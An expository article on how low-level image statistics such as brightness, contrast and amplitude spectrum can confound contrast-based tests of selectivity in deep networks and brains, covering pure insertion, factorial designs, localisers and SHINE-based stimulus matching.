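# Controlling low-level image confounds when testing what deep networks respond to

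## What a contrast design measures and which image statistics can mislead it

A contrast design compares responses to two or more sets of images and uses the difference to measure selectivity, a reliable preference for one kind of image. Suppose a researcher shows an image-recognition network 200 photographs of objects and 200 images of plain noise, in which each pixel is a random shade of grey, and finds that one small element of the network responds more strongly to the photographs. That difference alone does not show that the element responds to objects. Neuroscientists have used such differences to infer selectivity from brain scans and single neurons for decades, and people who study artificial networks adopted the method with few changes. For instance, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, looked for regions of a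 network that prefer faces, places or tools by comparing responses to 500 images of each kind.

Photographs differ from noise in many ways besides containing objects. They may be brighter or darker overall, and their lights and darks may be further apart or closer together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same shade, because walls, skies and faces are smooth, while in plain noise they are unrelated. Photographs also have long continuous edges, usually a subject near the middle, and colour, unless someone removed it. Any of these differences could drive the element, and the subtraction doesn't show which one did. Wood, Nuerk and colleagues (2008), in *Using parametric regressors to disentangle properties of multi-feature processes*, explain that a brain imaging comparison isolates one process when the stimuli differ in a single respect, and that this is hard to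 arrange with natural pictures or words. Even then, the method assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding one component leaves the processing of all the others unchanged.

### From activation to selectivity score

The element in the example is a unit, and the number a researcher records from it is its activation. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products. The network then rectifies the sum, most often with the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. One filter's outputs at all positions make up a feature map, or channel.

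Researchers differ over how much of a channel counts as one unit. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, count each position in each channel as a unit. By this count, the fifth layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network that much of this literature uses, has 43,264 units (13 × 13 positions in each of 256 channels). Others average each channel over all its positions and count it as one unit.

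It also matters whether activations are recorded before or after rectification. A simple edge filter has positive and negative weights that sum to zero. Before rectification, its outputs over a whole image are partly positive and partly negative, and they average close to zero for almost any image. After rectification, only the positive outputs remain, and their average grows with the image's luminance contrast. If the filter has no bias term, doubling every pixel's distance from mid-grey doubles that average. A channel that isn't sensitive to objects can therefore respond consistently more to one set of images than another because the sets differ in luminance contrast.

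Rectification can also hide information carried by the signs of activations. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, exchanged these signs between pairs of images inside ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The exchange had no effect after rectification because no negative values were left. When it was made just before rectification in the late layers, up to 88% of the network's predictions followed the image that supplied the signs.

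To turn activations into a selectivity score, a researcher averages them over each image set and scales the difference. The most useful scale for present purposes is d-prime:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the unit's mean activations for image sets A and B, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of its activations within each set, and the denominator is the pooled standard deviation. If the photographs give a mean of 12 with a standard deviation of 7, and the noise images, which all look much alike, give a mean of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of (49 + 1)/2, which is 5, and d-prime is (12 − 7)/5 = 1. If both sets of activations are normally distributed, a random photograph then activates the unit more than a random noise image about 76% of the time. Baek and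 colleagues score network units with this formula, and *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* applies it to recordings from face-selective neurons.

A common alternative divides the difference between the two means by their sum. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) introduced a version for network units that compares the class of images that activates a unit most with all the other classes. The unit in the example scores (12 − 7)/(12 + 7), or 0.26. This is below the cut-off of one third used in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, which compares networks with the face areas of macaque monkeys, even though the unit's d-prime of 1 is a respectable effect. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, so adding 10 to every activation lowers it to 0.13 but leaves d-prime at 1. It needs special rules when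 means are negative. As the mean for set B nears zero, the ratio approaches 1 however weak the response to set A, so means of 0.2 and 0.01 already give 0.90.

This last problem arises in practice because rectified units often output zero. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an AlexNet unit with a ratio of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Its output was zero for 596,734 of some 720,000 photographs, including 72 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures. D-prime handles this better because it takes the spread of activations into account, but like the ratio, it does not show why the two means differ.

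### What a researcher can compute from the pixels

A low-level statistic is a property that one can compute from the pixels without reference to objects. The two simplest are mean intensity $m$ and RMS image contrast $C$, where RMS stands for root mean square. For an image of $N$ pixels with values $x_i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white,

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \qquad\qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - m)^2}$$

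Image contrast in this sense is the standard deviation of the pixel values. If half the pixels have the value 0.2 and half have the value 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the image contrast is 0.3. If the two values are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the mean is still 0.5 but the image contrast falls to 0.1.

Mean intensity affects a unit's response whenever its filter weights do not add up to zero, because a brighter image then shifts every weighted sum by the same amount. Image contrast affects the response through rectification, as with the edge filter above. Lindsay notes that networks usually receive normalised images. The usual procedure does not remove differences in mean intensity or contrast between images, because it subtracts the same constant from every image and divides by another fixed constant, so a bright photograph remains brighter than a dark one.

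The intensity histogram records how many pixels have each shade. It contains more than the mean and the spread, but nothing about position, so randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels destroys the picture and leaves the histogram unchanged. Kurtosis is a useful summary of the histogram's shape. It is high when the values are sparse, meaning that most lie close to the average and a few lie very far out. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, raises the result to the fourth power and takes the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, noise that uses all shades equally often has 1.8, and a mid-grey image with 1% black pixels and 1% white pixels has 50. Researchers also compute kurtosis from the outputs of edge filters instead of raw pixels. Photographs typically score high on this measure because most places in a scene contain no edge and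 a few contain strong ones.

The remaining two statistics come from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a spatial frequency (how broad or fine its stripes are) and an orientation. The amplitude spectrum lists how strong each pattern is, and the phase spectrum lists where its light stripes fall. When many patterns have their light-to-dark transitions in the same place, they form an edge, so the phases determine where outlines and objects appear. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) illustrates this with satellite images. In a classic 1981 demonstration, Oppenheim and Lim combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another, and the result looked like the picture that supplied the phases.

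Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, describe more exactly what amplitude and phase each contribute. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, and the phases carry everything that involves more than two pixels at a time. Ricci and colleagues also found that simple networks learning to classify images use differences in amplitude before differences in phase, which is a reason to take the amplitude spectrum seriously as a confound.

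These statistics overlap. The amplitude spectrum determines the mean intensity, which is its value at zero frequency, and the image contrast, which follows from the combined strength of all the other values. Phase scrambling randomizes an image's phases but keeps its amplitudes, so it leaves the mean and contrast unchanged, apart from small errors when pixel values fall outside the range from black to white. It does change the histogram, usually making it closer to a bell curve, and therefore its kurtosis.

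In natural photographs, amplitude falls steeply as frequency rises. Researchers summarise this fall by the slope of a straight line fitted to the spectrum on log-log axes. Plain noise has a slope of zero because its fine and coarse patterns are equally strong. If all shades are equally common in the noise, its mean intensity is 0.50 and its image contrast is 0.29. *Objective Neural Markers of Identity Familiarization via Passive Exposure* (Nguyen, Ficco and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean intensity of 0.72, an image contrast of 0.26 and a slope of −1.70 for a set of portrait photographs. A unit that responds more to these portraits than to noise could be responding to their brightness or coarse patterns. Image contrast is an unlikely cause, because it is slightly higher in the noise.

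Low-level confounds can remain even when the noise is replaced with something more natural. In *Fixation-related potentials during a virtual navigation task*, which recorded what people looked at as they moved through a virtual scene, the objects were darker than the background (27.5 against 32.0 candelas per square metre) and had a slightly shallower spectrum. Software such as the SHINE toolbox can equate several of these properties across image sets. Nguyen and colleagues checked their image sets for differences in brightness, image contrast, spectrum and hue, but caution that such controls do not eliminate every confound.

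### Ordered series and their limits

Many experimenters use more than two conditions and build a graded contrast, a series of images that runs in several steps from noise to intact photograph. If the response rises at every step, the case for selectivity looks much stronger. Epidemiologists call this argument dose-response. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who said that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked daily added "a very great deal" to the fact that smokers die of it more often.

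Part of this extra strength is real. If the conditions made no difference and their averages differed only by chance, two averages would fall in the predicted order half the time, but five would do so only once in 120 times. An ordered series also rules out confounds that would produce a different order. For example, a researcher might blend the portraits measured by Nguyen and colleagues with plain noise, in steps of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% photograph. Averaging two unrelated images cancels some of the variation in each, so image contrast would start at 0.29, fall to about 0.19 at the halfway point and rise again to 0.26. A unit that merely followed image contrast would respond least in the middle of the series, so its responses would not match the predicted order.

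Mean intensity, however, rises evenly from 0.50 to 0.72 over the same five steps, and the share of coarse patterns also rises. A unit that tracked either of them would give a perfectly ordered response. Finer steps would not help, because adding more of the photograph also adds brightness. Shimonovich and colleagues make the same objection to dose-response relationships in medicine, which they judge "can easily arise from confounding". If crowded housing led people both to drink more and to catch tuberculosis, the disease would become more common with each additional drink even if alcohol were harmless. The problem is familiar in brain imaging, where the functional MRI signal rises steadily with the image contrast of the stimulus, as *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* describes. Any series in which image contrast increases can therefore produce an ordered response for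 that reason alone.

A graded response can therefore be explained in two ways. The unit may be responding to structure, the arrangement of edges and parts that makes an object recognisable, or to a statistic that changed along with the structure. Studies of human vision have produced results that favour each explanation. In *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity*, simple statistics of local light-dark differences predicted which categories of image evoked similar early brain responses and which categories people confused. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* reports brain regions that kept their preference for animals or for tools when the pictures in both categories had comparable overall image statistics.

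When an artificial network's response rises across a graded series of images, the shape of the curve cannot show whether the network is responding to structure or only to image statistics, because both explanations predict the rise. An experimenter can distinguish them only by changing the structure while holding the statistic constant, or by changing the statistic while holding the structure constant.

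## Subtraction and the object-naming test of pure insertion

In the 1860s, long before brain scanning, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed mental operations by subtracting one condition from another. In his simplest task, a person gave one fixed response to one expected signal. In a harder task, several signals could appear and the person responded to only one, which required telling them apart. In the hardest, different signals required different responses, so the person also had to choose between them. If the three tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, for example, subtraction would give 40 milliseconds for telling the signals apart and 50 for choosing a response.

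These figures are right only if the extra operation leaves the others unchanged. People can prepare a movement when they know which one is coming. In the hardest task they still have to choose, so the movement itself may take longer, and subtraction would wrongly count that delay as time spent choosing. In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg revised the method by varying two features of a task at once and checking whether their effects on reaction time added up.

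Brain imaging researchers returned to the simpler version. In 1988 Steven Petersen, Michael Posner and colleagues published a study of word processing that used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the brain. Raichle (1998) explains in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* that the method works because changes in brain cell activity almost always come with changes in local blood flow. According to *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET and fMRI studies*, the participants heard or saw single words and either took them in passively, repeated them, or came up with a related verb, such as "eat" for "cake".

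Each of these tasks seems to add an operation to the one before. Subtracting passive viewing from repetition should leave activity in the areas that produce speech, and subtracting repetition from verb generation should leave activity in those that process meaning. Petersen and colleagues concluded that the left extrastriate cortex (visual areas beyond the primary one) processes the visual forms of words, and that part of the left prefrontal cortex processes associations between meanings.

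Such conclusions depend on pure insertion, as Friston and Price (2001) explain in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*. Suppose that a region's response to a task with component A is $R_A$, and its response once component B has joined A is $R_{AB}$. Then

$$R_A = R_0 + a \qquad\qquad R_{AB} = R_0 + a + b + i$$

where $R_0$ is the resting level, $a$ and $b$ are the effects that each component has by itself, and $i$ is whatever arises only when both are present. Subtraction gives $R_{AB} - R_A = b + i$. Pure insertion is the claim that $i$, the interaction, is zero or small enough to ignore.

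In an experiment with images, $a$ might be a unit's response to the image contrast that noise and photographs share, and $b$ its response to structure found only in the photographs. Matching image contrast across the two sets makes $a$ cancel but not $i$, because the effect of structure may depend on image contrast.

### Objects, shapes and names

Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, tested pure insertion directly. They used a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The factors were whether people saw a recognisable object and whether they had to find the spoken form of a word (phonological retrieval). Six people had 12 PET scans each while they looked at coloured objects or at coloured shapes that depicted nothing. In some scans they said "yes" to every picture, and in the others they named the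 object or the shape's colour.

A region of the left inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, responded more to objects than to shapes when people had to name what they saw, but not when they only said "yes". Naming alone did not increase the region's activity, which was no higher when people named the colour of a shape than when they said "yes" to it. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern that Friston and Price describe.

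| | Say "yes" | Name the object or colour |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless shape | 50 | 50 |
| Object | 50 | 54 |

If A is the object factor and B the naming factor, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the interaction is

$$(A_1B_1 - A_0B_1) - (A_1B_0 - A_0B_0) = (54 - 50) - (50 - 50) = 4$$

The left-hand bracket gives the effect of seeing an object while naming, and the right-hand bracket gives the effect of seeing an object without naming. If pure insertion held, the two effects would be equal and their difference would be zero.

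A researcher with only two of the four conditions would have drawn the wrong conclusion, whichever two they were, because no single subtraction shows that the region responds only to the combination of object recognition and naming. Saying "yes" to objects minus saying "yes" to shapes gives zero, so the region appears to have no part in object recognition. Colour naming minus saying "yes" also gives zero, so it appears to have no part in naming. Object naming minus colour naming gives 4, which looks like a response to objects. Object naming minus saying "yes" to objects also gives 4, which looks like a response to naming.

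The factorial design also removes part of the low-level confound in image experiments. The objects and shapes must have differed in edges, area and other simple statistics. If such a difference adds the same amount to the response whether or not people are naming, it appears in both brackets and cancels. It would not cancel if naming made people look harder and so amplified the response to edges.

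The result itself calls for some caution. The map that Friston and Price reproduce uses a threshold of p < 0.05 without correction for the number of places tested, which is lenient for a whole-brain image. Naming also differed slightly between the two conditions, because people have to attend to shape to name an object but not to name a colour. The interaction might therefore come partly from attention to shape rather than from finding an object's name. Either way, pure insertion fails in this region, because the effect of showing an object depended on what people were doing with it.

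### What the alternatives assume

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* recommends factorial designs in place of subtraction. It measures a component's own effect by the main effect, which is the average difference the component makes across the levels of the other factor, and the integration of components by the interaction. A main effect is easy to interpret only if the interaction is small. In the table above, the main effect of objects is 2, the average of 4 and 0. The effect isn't 2 in either condition, and someone who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the region has a general response to objects.

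Crossing two factors also requires that each can vary without the other, and some image properties don't allow this. An image with zero image contrast is blank and has no edges, so an experimenter can cross structure with low and high image contrast but not with zero.

Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, applies the argument to the visual word forms that Petersen and colleagues had placed in the extrastriate cortex. Suppose this area responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters. People can hardly see a word without silently retrieving its sound, so the difference may be an interaction between that retrieval and the visual processing of any string of letters. One could test this by crossing the stimulus (letter strings or single characters) with the task (naming or not naming). Friston argues that "word-form area" would be a misleading name if the area stopped responding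 differently to words and non-words once magnetic stimulation had silenced the higher areas that handle sound.

In a conjunction analysis, the experimenter runs several subtractions that share only the component of interest and looks for regions that respond in all of them. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, show that in a factorial design, conjunctions reveal the activation that tasks share, while interactions reveal what is specific to each task. An effect that appears in every context is less likely to depend on any one of them. But conjunction still assumes that the subtractions have nothing else in common. If a researcher compares photographs with plain noise, stripes and blurred patches, and the photographs are brighter than all three, a unit that responds to brightness will respond more to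 the photographs in every comparison.

Parametric designs vary one factor in several steps, as a graded contrast does, to show the shape of the response. In one of Friston's examples, people saw words for between 150 and 750 milliseconds. The response of the extrastriate cortex rose with every increase in duration, but less steeply at longer durations. Friston offers two explanations, and the curve is compatible with both. Attention may boost the response to very brief words, which fits the finding that the anterior cingulate, a frontal region, was most active at the shortest exposure. Alternatively, the visual areas may adapt while a word stays on the screen.

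Another of his examples shows how a graded response can depend on context. People heard a letter and either repeated it or produced a word that began with it, at various rates. As the rate increased, activity in part of the posterior temporal cortex increased when people repeated letters but decreased when they produced words. If the experimenters had used only one task, they would have found an orderly relationship and had no reason to doubt that it was general.

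Analysts usually fit all these designs with a general linear model, which treats the response as a weighted sum of the experimental variables. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes how such models replaced simple subtraction and then drew criticism for assuming that the brain combines processes linearly. Analysts can add a term for an interaction only if the design lets them estimate it.

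### The case for subtraction and localisers

Van Orden and Paap (1997) went much further than Friston. In *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind in the Parts of the Brain*, they accused subtractive imaging of circular logic, arguing that researchers assume a task divides into certain components, subtract accordingly, and then take the resulting activations as evidence that the components exist. The philosopher Adina Roskies replied in "Saving subtraction" that the method is neither fundamentally flawed nor unfalsifiable, and that it can bear on the nature of mind, although she accepted some of the criticisms and identified three assumptions that imaging does need. The object-naming experiment supports her on falsifiability, because it tested a prediction of pure insertion and the prediction failed.

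Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, points out that psychologists also rely on pure insertion outside brain scanning, since anyone who compares two conditions tries to make them differ only in the process of interest. He defends a cautious use of such comparisons, which he calls forward inference. If one theory predicts that two conditions involve different processes and a rival theory predicts that they don't, a qualitative difference in brain activity favours the first theory. In his example, from recognition memory, one part of the brain was more active when people remembered the occasion on which they had seen a word, and another when the word merely felt familiar. This counts against theories in which the two experiences differ only in the strength of a single memory signal.

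Henson requires more of a "qualitative" difference than two maps that look different. The effect of condition must differ between the regions, and activity in both regions must rise, or in both must fall, relative to a baseline in at least one condition. Otherwise a single process could be exciting one region and inhibiting the other. The strongest evidence is a crossover, in which one region responds more to the first condition and the other responds more to the second. Even then, the inference depends on which theories are being considered. In a follow-up experiment, Henson and colleagues found that activity in the region associated with familiarity tracked how unsure people were. A single-signal theory can explain this if people check their answers when they are uncertain.

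Henson also argues that a possible confound deserves attention if it connects with an existing theory and experimenters can vary it independently of the process of interest. The complaint that one condition is "more difficult" often doesn't meet these criteria. Image contrast and brightness do, because there are good accounts of how they drive visual responses and they can be changed with a few lines of code.

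The sharpest dispute was about functional localisers. A localiser is a short, separate contrast design used to find a region in each person's brain before the main experiment. To find the fusiform face area, for example, researchers show faces and objects and mark the part of the fusiform gyrus that responds more to faces. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended the practice against a critique by Friston and colleagues. These regions vary in position from person to person, so averaging brains at fixed coordinates mixes each region with its neighbours. Testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of points also makes small effects easier to detect. Without this restriction, many researchers did not correct for the number of tests. In a database of 1,705 articles that gave p values for brain locations, 49% reported only uncorrected ones.

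Their other main argument is that the data used to choose a point should be independent of the data used to measure the effect there. If a researcher searches for the point with the largest difference between two tasks and then reports the difference at that point from the same data, noise contributes to both steps and inflates the result. A separate localiser prevents this, because a chance fluctuation in the first set of data will not recur in the second.

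Saxe and colleagues illustrate the approach with the parahippocampal place area, which Epstein and Kanwisher described in 1998. An initial experiment found that it responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. Furnished rooms contain many objects as well as a spatial layout, so the next experiment showed furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture alone, randomly rearranged. The region responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, suggesting that it was responding to layout. The localiser had only identified the region, and further conditions were needed to establish what it was responding to.

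In a commentary on *Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) agree that brains vary and that a search needs constraints. They object that using a separate localiser means assuming that a region's selectivity does not depend on context. For example, if a face localiser uses a memory task and the main experiment uses a different task, the researcher can't separate a response to faces from the effect of the task. Friston and Price describe some evidence that context matters. In an experiment with degraded pictures, an inferotemporal region responded more to faces than to objects only when activity in the parietal cortex was high. Friston and Henson would therefore make the localising comparison one factor of the main experiment, use it to choose the region, and test only effects that are statistically independent of it.

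The two sides also disagreed about statistical power. Saxe and colleagues argue that extra conditions leave fewer measurements for the ones that matter, and Friston and Henson answer that pooling all the data gives more power. For a balanced two-by-two design with a fixed number of equally noisy scans, the arithmetic partly supports each side. The main effect is as precise as a simple subtraction that uses all the scans, because every scan contributes to it. But the standard error of the interaction is twice as large, and a comparison between just two of the four cells is also less precise than the simple subtraction, because it uses half the scans.

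Researchers still use functional regions of interest, which Friston and Henson expected to disappear, and have since applied localisers to artificial networks. The practical case for localisers is weaker there, because a researcher can record every unit, show it as many images as necessary and add the conditions for a factorial design with little extra effort. Researchers still need independent data, because the units with the largest differences on one set of images will tend to show smaller differences on new ones.

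### Localisers in artificial networks

In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) proposed mapping a language model the way functional MRI maps a brain. They used Galactica-125M, a small model from Meta. In each run, they alternated ten blocks of prompts on one topic with eleven control blocks of prompts on a random mix of other topics. For each of 259,744 internal values, they fitted a statistical model with one variable that was 1 during the topic blocks and 0 during the control blocks. Pathology and medical imaging activated overlapping sets of values, and the researchers could identify the topic of a run using the sets found in other runs.

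As a check, Nencka and colleagues compared strings of random words with the control prompts, and one set of control prompts with another. Few values passed the threshold in these comparisons, so the method was not simply producing spurious differences. But prompts about pathology differ from prompts about other subjects in vocabulary as well as in topic. The researchers limited how often a word could recur within each list, but this did not make the words in the two conditions alike. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a value that responds to a few medical terms from one that responds to the subject of pathology. Differences in brightness can confound comparisons between photographs in the same way.

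Earlier work had found that switching off units chosen by a language localiser damaged language performance. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable result for reasoning about beliefs or mathematics in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. Its control conditions were stories about outdated photographs and easy arithmetic. Switching off the most strongly activated 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than switching off random units or the least activated ones.

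Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also applied the method to models that generate images from text, in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They wanted to find the parts of a model that respond to a concept such as a parachute, so that they could remove the concept by retraining those parts. They call this search model functional localization. The model is in its task state when given a prompt that names the concept, and in its resting state, the control condition, when given an empty prompt. Their basic element is a whole linear module, which is much larger than a unit in the sense used so far. A linear module multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector.

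At every step of image generation, Li and colleagues subtract a summary of each module's input from the same summary of its output. They average the differences over several random starting points, which gives each module one curve for the concept and one for the empty prompt. They count a module as responsive to the concept if its two curves are not significantly correlated.

An empty prompt is a weak control because, besides lacking the concept "parachute", it contains no words and does not ask for any particular image. A module that behaved differently whenever there was text would qualify for every concept. A prompt naming a different object would be a better control. Using correlation creates further problems. If a module's response doubled at every step when the prompt named a parachute, the two curves would correlate perfectly and the procedure would miss the module. A module with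 noisy curves could qualify because the test failed to detect a real correlation.

### Two units that violate pure insertion

Ordinary network operations produce interactions, as brains do, and two small examples show how. Let $S$ be structure (1 if present, 0 if absent), and let $E$ be contrast energy, which measures the strength of an image's lights and darks and grows with image contrast. The units of $E$ are arbitrary. In the first example, $E = 0$ means the lower of two levels, not a blank image.

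Take a unit that adds its inputs, subtracts a threshold of 1 and applies the ReLU function:

$$r = \max(0,\; S + E - 1)$$

| Structure $S$ | Contrast energy $E$ | Sum before ReLU | Response after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding structure changes the response by 0 when $E$ is 0 and by 1 when $E$ is 1, so the interaction is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. Friston and Price describe the same pattern in the inferotemporal cortex, where only the combination of object and naming had an effect. Comparing strong photographs with faint noise would give a difference of 1 between the bottom and top rows of the table. It would be a mistake to attribute this difference to structure alone or to contrast energy alone, because neither produces a response without the other.

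Structure and contrast energy do not interact before the ReLU. Structure raises the sum by 1 at both energies, from −1 to 0 at the lower and from 0 to 1 at the higher. Pure insertion therefore holds for this unit before the ReLU but fails after it. Two researchers using the same images and network could reach opposite conclusions about whether structure and contrast energy interact if one recorded before the ReLU and the other after it.

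The other unit divides its response to structure by a quantity that grows with contrast energy:

$$r = \frac{2S}{1 + E}$$

This kind of division keeps strong inputs from overwhelming a network, and AlexNet applies a version of it across neighbouring channels. Without structure, the response is always zero. With structure, it is 2/2 = 1 when $E$ is 1 and 2/4 = 0.5 when $E$ is 3. Raising $E$ from 1 to 3 therefore halves the effect of structure, giving an interaction of −0.5. The effect is larger for lower-energy images, the reverse of the ReLU unit.

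For the dividing unit, a change of scale can remove the interaction. Taking logarithms turns multiplication and division into addition and subtraction:

$$\log r = \log 2 + \log S - \log(1 + E)$$

Structure and contrast energy now contribute separate terms. Because zero has no logarithm, the comparison needs two positive amounts of structure, say 1 and 2. The responses are 1 and 2 when $E$ is 1, and 0.5 and 1 when $E$ is 3. The differences are 1 and 0.5, which is an interaction. But the response doubles in both cases, so the two differences are equal on a logarithmic scale.

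Network researchers constantly choose between such scales, often without realizing it. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that two classes start with equal scores, and that structure and contrast energy each raise the score of the same class by 2 relative to the other. Their effects on the raw scores add. But adding either one first raises that class's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and adding the other then raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98. An experimenter who used probabilities would find that structure has a much smaller effect in images with high contrast energy, although there is no such interaction in the raw scores.

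Some interactions survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. One is a crossover, in which structure raises a response at one level of energy and lowers it at another. Henson puts so much weight on crossovers because the relation between neural activity and blood flow may differ from one brain region to another. An effect that is exactly zero in one context and positive in another also survives, because the rescaling keeps equal values equal and unequal values unequal. No such rescaling of the ReLU unit's output can therefore restore the additive pattern, which can be recovered only by recording the sum before the ReLU discards the negative values. The argument is less secure for the inferotemporal region, because an experiment with six people can fail to detect a small effect but can't show that it is zero.

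Experimenters often hold contrast energy constant instead of crossing it with structure, either by equating it across image sets or by editing a single object out of a photograph. But this measures the effect of structure at only one energy level. For the ReLU unit, image sets matched at the lower energy would show no effect of structure, and sets matched at the higher energy would show an effect of 1. To test whether the effect is general, a researcher has to match the images at two or more levels, which makes the experiment a factorial design.

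## Equating luminance, contrast and spectrum with the SHINE toolbox

The surest way to avoid image differences between two conditions is to use the same images in both. In 2001, Tanaka and Curran showed the same photographs of dogs and birds to dog experts and bird experts. Image properties therefore could not explain why the experts' brain activity differed for the animals they knew best. This approach is impossible when comparing faces with houses, or photographs with noise. The usual substitute is stimulus matching, which means altering or choosing images to equalize selected statistics across conditions.

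The standard tool for altering images is SHINE, a free set of MATLAB functions for greyscale pictures. *Controlling low-level image properties* (Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works and why psychologists needed it. In some recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, responses to faces and objects first differed about 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, while in others they differed after 50 to 80 milliseconds. The studies also differed in how well they controlled their images, which may explain part of the disagreement.

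### Scaling the mean and standard deviation

SHINE's mildest operation gives every image the same mean intensity and the same image contrast. If an image has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the targets are $M$ and $S$, each pixel value $x$ becomes

$$x' = S\,\frac{x - m}{s} + M$$

By default, $M$ is the average of the images' means and $S$ is the average of their standard deviations. Two four-pixel images illustrate the effect.

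| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 40, 60, 60 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 25 and 11.18 | 50 and 10 |
| Scaled pixels | 23.3, 32.8, 42.2, 51.7 | 26.9, 26.9, 48.1, 48.1 |
| New mean and standard deviation | 37.5 and 10.59 | 37.5 and 10.59 |
| Kurtosis before and after | 1.64 | 1 |

Scaling does not change the kurtosis, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Standardised this way, A's pixels are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before and after scaling. Their fourth powers are 3.24, 0.04, 0.04 and 3.24, which average 1.64. B's standardised pixels are all −1 or 1, so their fourth powers average 1.

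A unit can still respond differently to A and B after their mean intensity and image contrast are equated. Suppose the unit subtracts 50 from each scaled pixel, applies the ReLU function and averages the results. Its output is positive for A, which has one pixel above 50, and zero for B, which has none.

Scaling distorts an image little, since it keeps the spatial arrangement and multiplies every wave pattern by the same factor. But scaled values may fall below black or above white, and clipping them to that range changes the mean and standard deviation again. Equating whole images can also turn the background into a clue. If a bright object and a dark object appear in separate images on the same mid-grey, the bright object's background ends up darker than the dark object's. SHINE can process object and background separately to avoid this.

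### Exact histogram specification

Exact histogram specification gives images the same intensity histogram, and therefore the same mean, image contrast, kurtosis and every other property that doesn't depend on pixel position. The program sorts each image's pixels from darkest to lightest and assigns them the values of a target list in the same order. The target can be the average of the sorted values across images, which is 25, 30, 45 and 50 for the original images A and B. Both images then have a kurtosis of 1.22 and differ only in where the values appear.

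In image B, the two pixels of 40 must become 25 and 30. Because their original values are equal, SHINE chooses at random which pixel gets which new value. This adds noise wherever a photograph has many pixels of the same shade. Willenbockel and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with two uniform patches, one with the value 100 and the other with the value 200. After matching, half the pixels in each patch are 100 and half are 200, in random positions, so the histograms match exactly but both patches are speckled.

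SHINE can reduce the damage with a method from *Exact Histogram Specification Optimized for Structural Similarity* (Avanaki, 2009). The method uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for uncorrelated ones. The program matches the histogram, calculates which small pixel changes would increase the result's SSIM with the original, makes those changes and matches the histogram again. Each round ends with the exact target histogram and, usually, an image more similar to the original than the previous round's. The extra rounds take longer to run, which matters for very large image sets.

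The choice of target determines which condition's images are altered more. In one demonstration, Willenbockel and colleagues matched a face and a greeble, an invented object common in recognition experiments, to the average histogram of several other faces. This altered the greeble more than the face. An experiment with such images would compare lightly edited faces with heavily edited greebles, and a unit sensitive to the noise from editing could appear selective for one category. Using the average histogram of both categories as the target spreads the alteration more evenly.

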